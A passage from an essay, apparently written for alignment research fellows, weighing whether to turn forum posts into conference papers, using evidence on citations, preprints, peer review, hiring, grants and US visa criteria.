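Suppose a forum has 100 posts, of which 20 are strong and will get 10 citations each in any form, while the other 80 will get 2 each. Authors convert 15 of the strong posts and 5 of the ordinary ones. The converted posts then average

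(15 × 10 + 5 × 2) ÷ 20 = 8 citations,

and the rest average

(5 × 10 + 75 × 2) ÷ 80 = 2.5.

The papers appear to attract more than three times as many citations, although in this example conversion made no difference to any of them.

Authors can tell which of their papers are better. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that when people ranked their own submissions to ICML 2023, the rankings predicted later citations. Manheim's choices fit this pattern. He pushed for the Goodhart post to become a paper because he already thought it deserved to be one.

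### Preprints and the chance of acceptance

Authors sometimes hope that an early preprint will also help a paper get into a conference. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 and found that papers already on arXiv before the review deadline had an acceptance rate about 10 percentage points higher than the rest. They then matched each of the 1,486 early preprints with a submission similar in 18 ways, including its topic, its length and how often people had cited its authors. In the three years after each paper became public, the early preprints still received 2.13 times as many citations as their matches.

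Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign that the early preprints were better papers in ways the matching had missed, so they used citations to correct for the difference. For example, if early preprints were 7 points more likely to be accepted and 5 points more likely to become highly cited, they would attribute only the remaining 2 points to posting early. They tried nine versions of this correction, and in seven the estimated effect was below 4 points. The two versions they considered most reliable gave −2.6 and +2.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

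The correction works only if posting early doesn't itself attract citations, but Brauner thinks it does. If he is right, Elazar and colleagues subtracted too much and the real effect on acceptance is larger than they estimated. The figure of 2.13 also mixes the quality of the papers with any publicity they gained, so it doesn't measure what arXiv adds.

The study found no clear difference between famous and unknown authors, but more recent work suggests there may be one. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at 10,416 borderline ICLR papers, where a senior reviewer called an area chair decides whether to accept. Among papers with similar review scores, if a preprint had revealed who the authors were, teams without anyone from a top-25 computer-science institution had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower than teams with such an author. Without a preprint, the gap was 0.2 points.

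A fellow has little reason to worry much about this. About 38% of the submissions in the study were close to the line, so even if the whole gap were a penalty for unknown authors, a typical submission would lose about 1.3 points. Part of the gap may instead be a bonus for well-placed authors. The researchers found no evidence that the area chairs held anyone to a higher standard, so the chairs may also have been responding to real differences in quality. An author who has already signed a forum post about the work has also given up most of the anonymity that a preprint would remove.

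### Splitting citations between two versions

Some people will keep citing the post after the paper exists. Garrabrant published "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong on 30 December 2017, and the preprint followed about ten weeks later under a different title. One forum's reference page on Goodhart's law still recommends the post and omits the paper, which the economics database lists.

Citation databases count citations by identifier or title, so they usually treat a post and a paper as separate works, if they include the post at all. If 20 people cite the post and 30 cite the paper, the author's Google Scholar profile will probably show 30. Colavizza and colleagues had the same problem with preprints, which have different identifiers from the journal articles they become.

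The person named first can also change when a post becomes a paper. Garrabrant came up with the four ways in which a measure can fail, but Manheim, who did much of the work of turning them into a paper, is its first author. Anyone who cites only the paper will therefore put Manheim's name first. The paper's abstract credits Garrabrant's earlier discussion. In *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant described the paper as a write-up of his taxonomy and pointed readers to it. Authors who have a paid writer or a volunteer convert a post should agree beforehand whose name comes first.

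Authors can easily connect the two versions by citing the post in the paper and linking to the paper from the post. Using the same title for both, as Shai did for his work on belief states, makes them easier to match. An author who changed the title for anonymous review can change it back after the decision.

### Jobs, grants and visas

MATS scholars have consistently said they lack publications. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. This was a larger share than at the start, possibly because scholars had learned what employers look for. In the following winter's cohort, the share fell during the programme, but publications were still the most common obstacle at the end.

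These are the scholars' own beliefs about employers, and their mentors' estimates suggest that a paper isn't enough to get hired. Mentors thought 43 scholars (77%) were capable of a top-conference paper that winter, but that only 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI laboratory. So in the mentors' opinion, at least 20 scholars could write such a paper but not get such an offer.

Funders within the field have been willing to pay for work without a formal paper. That winter, 42 scholars asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, for money to continue their research, and it funded 30 of them (71%). Most had just finished a ten-week programme. MATS had them write a research plan modelled on the fund's application form, explaining the danger they were addressing and how their project would reduce it. A good plan and a mentor's support were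 apparently enough for many of them, regardless of what they had published.

The fellow from the winter 2026 programme, who arrived with no doctorate and no first-author papers at highly rated conferences, also put a mentor's opinion first. The fellow advised others in that position to work on their project and earn a good reference instead of applying for jobs during the programme. This advice compares research with job applications, so it isn't evidence that references matter more than papers, and time spent on the project can lead to both a reference and a paper. The fellow added that being able to mention MATS created opportunities by itself.

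Universities and other employers outside alignment have less reason to trust a mentor they don't know. Colavizza and colleagues note that earlier studies have suggested preprints especially help the careers of early-career researchers. An applicant can list a dated preprint while a conference is still considering the paper. A forum post also has a date and a link, but a hiring committee that has never heard of LessWrong may not know how to judge it.

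Some researchers need publications to work in the United States. The O-1A visa is for people of extraordinary ability in science and several other fields. Applicants without a major international award generally have to provide at least three of the eight kinds of evidence listed in US regulations. One is authorship of scholarly articles in professional journals or other major media. A conference paper fits that description much better than a forum post, and a preprint is harder to classify because nobody has reviewed it. Another kind of evidence is having judged other people's work, so the reviewing that ICML and ICLR require from authors may also help. The EB-1A green card has similar criteria. Officials consider the whole record, so a single paper won't get anyone a visa, but someone who needs to meet these criteria has a good reason to finish a paper that would otherwise be optional.

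### Whether credit is reason enough

Sceptics say that authors go through formal submission mainly to get credit. For someone early in a career this is often true, and it isn't necessarily a criticism. Suppose a paper takes 130 hours and a job would pay for 2,000 hours of research over the next year. The author gets the time back, on average, if the paper raises the chance of getting the job by

130 ÷ 2,000 = 6.5 percentage points.

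The field as a whole may gain nothing when credit helps an author get a job. If an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken the job, the same research gets done and the 130 hours spent on the formal version are lost. Credit benefits other people when it brings in money that would have gone to a different field, such as funding for a university post, or when it helps employers and funders choose better researchers.

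An accepted paper gives an employer some evidence that an applicant is a strong researcher. Suppose half of a group of applicants are strong, and a conference accepts 40% of the strong applicants' papers and 15% of the others'. An accepted paper then raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 50% to 73%, while a rejected paper lowers it only to 41%. A rejection shouldn't count for much in this example, and the inconsistent decisions in the NeurIPS experiments are another reason for employers to give it little weight.

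The credit from a paper is most useful to authors who have to convince people outside alignment. University departments and visa officials can't judge the research themselves, so they rely on the conference's decision to accept the paper. Employers who know the field need that decision much less, because they can learn more by reading the post and calling the mentor.

Acceptance isn't a good guide to whether the work will matter later. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2019 often collected many citations, although accepted ones generally did better. In computer systems research, papers at more selective conferences tend to have more citations, but *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes that this may be partly because authors send less promising papers to easier venues. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*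 found only a weak link between NeurIPS 2014 reviewers' ratings of a paper's likely impact and its later citations.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* likewise found that ICLR review scores didn't predict which papers would change the direction of later research. It suggests that reviewers select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. Those criteria are reasonable for a conference, but an alignment researcher who chooses projects by them will tend to avoid questions that take years to yield results or that few reviewers recognise.

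Authors can also improve their chances of acceptance in ways unrelated to the research. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) examined reviews from ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation, and found that reviewers gave higher scores to submissions that cited them. The effect was large enough that it could affect acceptance. Guessing the likely reviewers and adding a few references to their work may help an author as much as spending a week on another experiment.

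Some evidence suggests that wanting publications already affects what fellows study. When the share of MATS scholars worried about their publication record fell in winter 2023–24, MATS suggested that scholars had focused more deliberately on publishable projects, while earlier scholars had kept changing direction or done work they couldn't publish. MATS regarded this as progress, and it probably was for someone who would otherwise have finished nothing. But Byrnes and Dai worried about this kind of adjustment, and MATS didn't report which questions the scholars had passed over.

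Once a result is finished, its research question is settled, so most of this danger has passed. A fellow who needs a job, a grant or a visa can reasonably turn a good post into a paper for the credit alone, if the work takes a few weeks and the claims stay the same. Credit is a much worse reason for choosing the next project. Someone with secure funding whose colleagues already know the work has little reason to turn a post into a paper, unless readers outside the forum could use it.
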